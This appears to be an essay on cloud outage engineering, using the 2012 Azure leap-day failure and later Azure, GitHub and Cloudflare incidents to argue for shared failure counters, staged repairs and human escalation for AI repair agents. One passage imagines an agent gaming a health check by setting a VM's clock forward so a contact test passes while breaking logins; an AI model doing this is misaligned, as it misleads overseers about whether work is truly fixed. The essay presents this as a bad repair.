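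Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) examines an outage in which checking each repair separately failed to protect Azure. Microsoft was preparing to repair one optical network device in its West US region when a software defect extended the job to every such device on the routes out of a datacentre. According to Microsoft's review, which the post quotes, the safety check approved each device individually and did not assess the effect of isolating them all at once. The disruption lasted about five hours. Azure's automatic recovery system tried several times to restore the devices, but it needed the connection that the outage had cut. For the same reason, a shared counter and its off switch would have to work without relying on the system under repair.

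Retries can also do harm just because there are too many of them. In a GitHub outage described by Surfing Complexity, a bug in a code editor made it retry failed requests so often that traffic to one service rose about tenfold, which delayed recovery.

A shared limit can block useful work. Mohammadi's account let through only 14% of the orders in the sudden rush, and once it was used up, ordinary orders had to wait for the next period. Smaller limits for separate groups reduced this problem. A repair system might similarly suspend only the repairs that respond to the same symptom, so that agents could still clear full disks while nobody was allowed to re-create virtual machines.

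### Leap day with an agent on every server

In the same invented cluster as before, each of the 1,000 servers has seven virtual machines. At 4:00 PM customers launch ten new virtual machines on ten different servers. This time an AI agent looks after each server, but it follows the 2012 rules for timeouts, handover and service healing.

In the first version, each agent has only a private counter. In the second, the agents also report every timeout to a shared counter, which suspends all repairs and calls a person if it receives five reports within 25 minutes.

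| Time | Private counters | Shared counter |
|---|---|---|
| 4:25 PM (25 minutes) | Ten agents each record one timeout and restart a machine. Ten machines are down. | The counter receives ten reports, suspends repairs and calls a person. Ten machines are down. |
| 5:15 PM (75 minutes) | Each agent records a third timeout and blames its server. The platform re-creates 80 machines elsewhere, 70 of which had been working. All 80 are down. | The agents change nothing. The 70 working machines keep running, and ten are down. |
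| 6:30 PM (150 minutes) | Another 80 agents record a third timeout. In total, 90 servers are out of service and 640 machines are down. | The agents still change nothing. Ten machines are down, plus any that customers have launched since. |

If each agent keeps a private count of failures, every agent follows its rules and none records more than three failures. The 2012 platform would have done better, because an HI threshold of 50 would have stopped the repairs at 6:30 PM with 80 machines down.

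A limit of five timeouts would rarely cause a false alarm. In the earlier examples, a cluster had one hardware failure a day, and hardware caused 9% of first failures. That makes about 11 first failures a day, or 0.19 in 25 minutes. If failures are independent, the chance of five or more in one such period is about 1 in 500,000, or one false alarm in roughly 25 years. A failed rack would not trigger the rule either, because its agents would go silent instead of reporting timeouts.

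The counter would have alerted a person 50 minutes before the actual alarm. If the engineers had still taken 83 minutes to find the bug, they would have found it at 5:48 PM. They would still have had to disable customers' launches, because the counter does not stop those.

If the ten new machines had been in ten different clusters, no cluster's counter would have reached five. Counting timeouts across the whole platform would not be enough to fix this, because 100 clusters would normally produce about 19 in 25 minutes. The shared record should therefore include successes as well. If 1% of new machines normally time out, the chance of five independent timeouts in a row is 1 in 10 billion. Every new machine failed on leap day, so five launches anywhere would have been enough to raise the alarm.

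### An agent that reads the certificate error

An AI agent with access to the new virtual machine could look inside it after a minute instead of waiting for the guest agent to make contact. It could find that the guest agent had exited and search for an error message. Microsoft does not say whether the guest agent left one. If it did not, the AI agent could run the guest agent again and watch it fail.

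Even early AI agents could sometimes use such error messages. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested prototype agents that managed Azure virtual machines. After repeated failures, the agents sometimes retrieved the error logs and corrected their mistakes. Today's models are much stronger and would easily understand an error message about the date 29 February 2013. They would also see from it that replacing the server would not help.

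Finding the bug at 4:05 PM instead of 6:38 PM would have saved about two and a half of the 13 hours that most clusters waited for the fix. An agent might also have written and released the fix sooner, but the fix would still have needed testing.

A correct diagnosis could also lead to a bad repair. The repair agent could set the virtual machine's clock forward to 1 March so that the guest agent could create its certificate and start normally. A test that checked only whether the guest agent made contact would then pass. But a wrong clock can stop a machine from logging in to other systems, and agents on other servers might each invent a different workaround. An agent that finds a cause other servers are likely to share should report it to all the agents and leave the machine as it is. Engineers or agents can then prepare one fix for all the affected servers.

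### People as the last resort

Engineers found the bug in 83 minutes, which no host agent could have done, but they also cut off the seven clusters. Escalation had given them control without the built-in limit that applied to the software.

Surfing Complexity's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* proposes that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either a manual attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour by a system meant to improve reliability. The leap-day outage involved both, although the initial problem was not minor. The conjecture does not show that either kind of repair does more harm than good, because people seldom write about repairs that work.

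Engineers disagree about how much to leave to agents. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) wants agents to respond first and call a person only for a new kind of problem. Tane has founded a company based on this idea. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using the company's Claude model to check alerts about failures in its software build systems and decide whether they can wait until morning, partly because people tire of checking every alert. In slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Papapanagiotou (2025) proposes giving agents read-only access by default and requiring a preview, a reason and a person's confirmation for every change.

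Tane's rule would have been hard to apply on leap day, because a virtual machine that fails to start is an ordinary event. Only the number of failures was unusual, so a shared count of failures would have to trigger the call.

Papapanagiotou's rule takes a lot of staff time at a large scale. If approving each repair took five minutes, the 3,000 daily incidents in Malik's network would require 250 hours of work a day, or the full shifts of 31 people. Malik warns that engineers start to ignore an AI system that makes too many recommendations, and he prefers built-in limits on the agents to human approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related risk, that the volume of activity will tire human supervisors and lead them to accept the machine's judgment without checking it.

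Having an operator approve repairs one at a time would also have been a poor defence on leap day, because the operator would have received a stream of requests to replace a faulty server, each of them reasonable. It would have been more useful to tell the operator that ten new machines had failed in a row and ask whether to stop all repairs. That decision draws on what people did best in 2012, which was finding a common cause and deciding what to do about the platform as a whole.

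Malik complains that organisations treat a person's mistake as a lesson but an AI's as a system failure. What happened to the seven clusters is a good argument for judging both by the same standard.

### The same stages for every fix

People and agents can both produce a bad fix, so it makes sense to put all fixes through the same staged deployment. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, reached a similar conclusion about emergency changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare's outages of 18 November and 5 December 2025 both followed settings changes that reached its whole network almost instantly. The first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

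Cloudflare's chief technology officer, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, wrote that data used to respond quickly to threats needs the same health checks and quick rollback as new software. In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished making its configuration changes safer. It had also revised its "break glass" procedures for bypassing normal controls in an emergency.

For AI agents, staging has to cover small repairs as well as new software. If a thousand agents restart a thousand servers within an hour, the effect is much like a blast update, even though each agent has changed only one machine. The first repair should serve as a trial for the rest. The platform would re-create one virtual machine and check that it answers a request from outside before allowing a few more.

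Ending a suspension requires the same care, because all the waiting repairs may otherwise start together. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a related problem with the network gateways that connect customers to Azure. After an incident that ended on 1 October 2026, Microsoft said it would make paused updates resume in stages rather than on many gateways at once.

Staging keeps customers offline while engineers wait, which is the main objection to it, but the wait can be short. In the same incident, Microsoft undid a faulty change in one region first, checked the result and finished all the affected regions within an hour of starting. Skipping staging is reasonable when a bad fix can do little further damage, as in the seven clusters at 5:40 AM. A person should make that judgment, because an agent that has misdiagnosed the problem may also be wrong about what is still working.

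Staging also helps when staff are overloaded or approve fixes carelessly. Software can run most of the checks between stages and call a person only if one fails, so engineers have fewer requests to review. A trial produces evidence about a fix even if the person who approved it barely read it. But someone still has to choose the right checks, as the missing network test showed in 2012.
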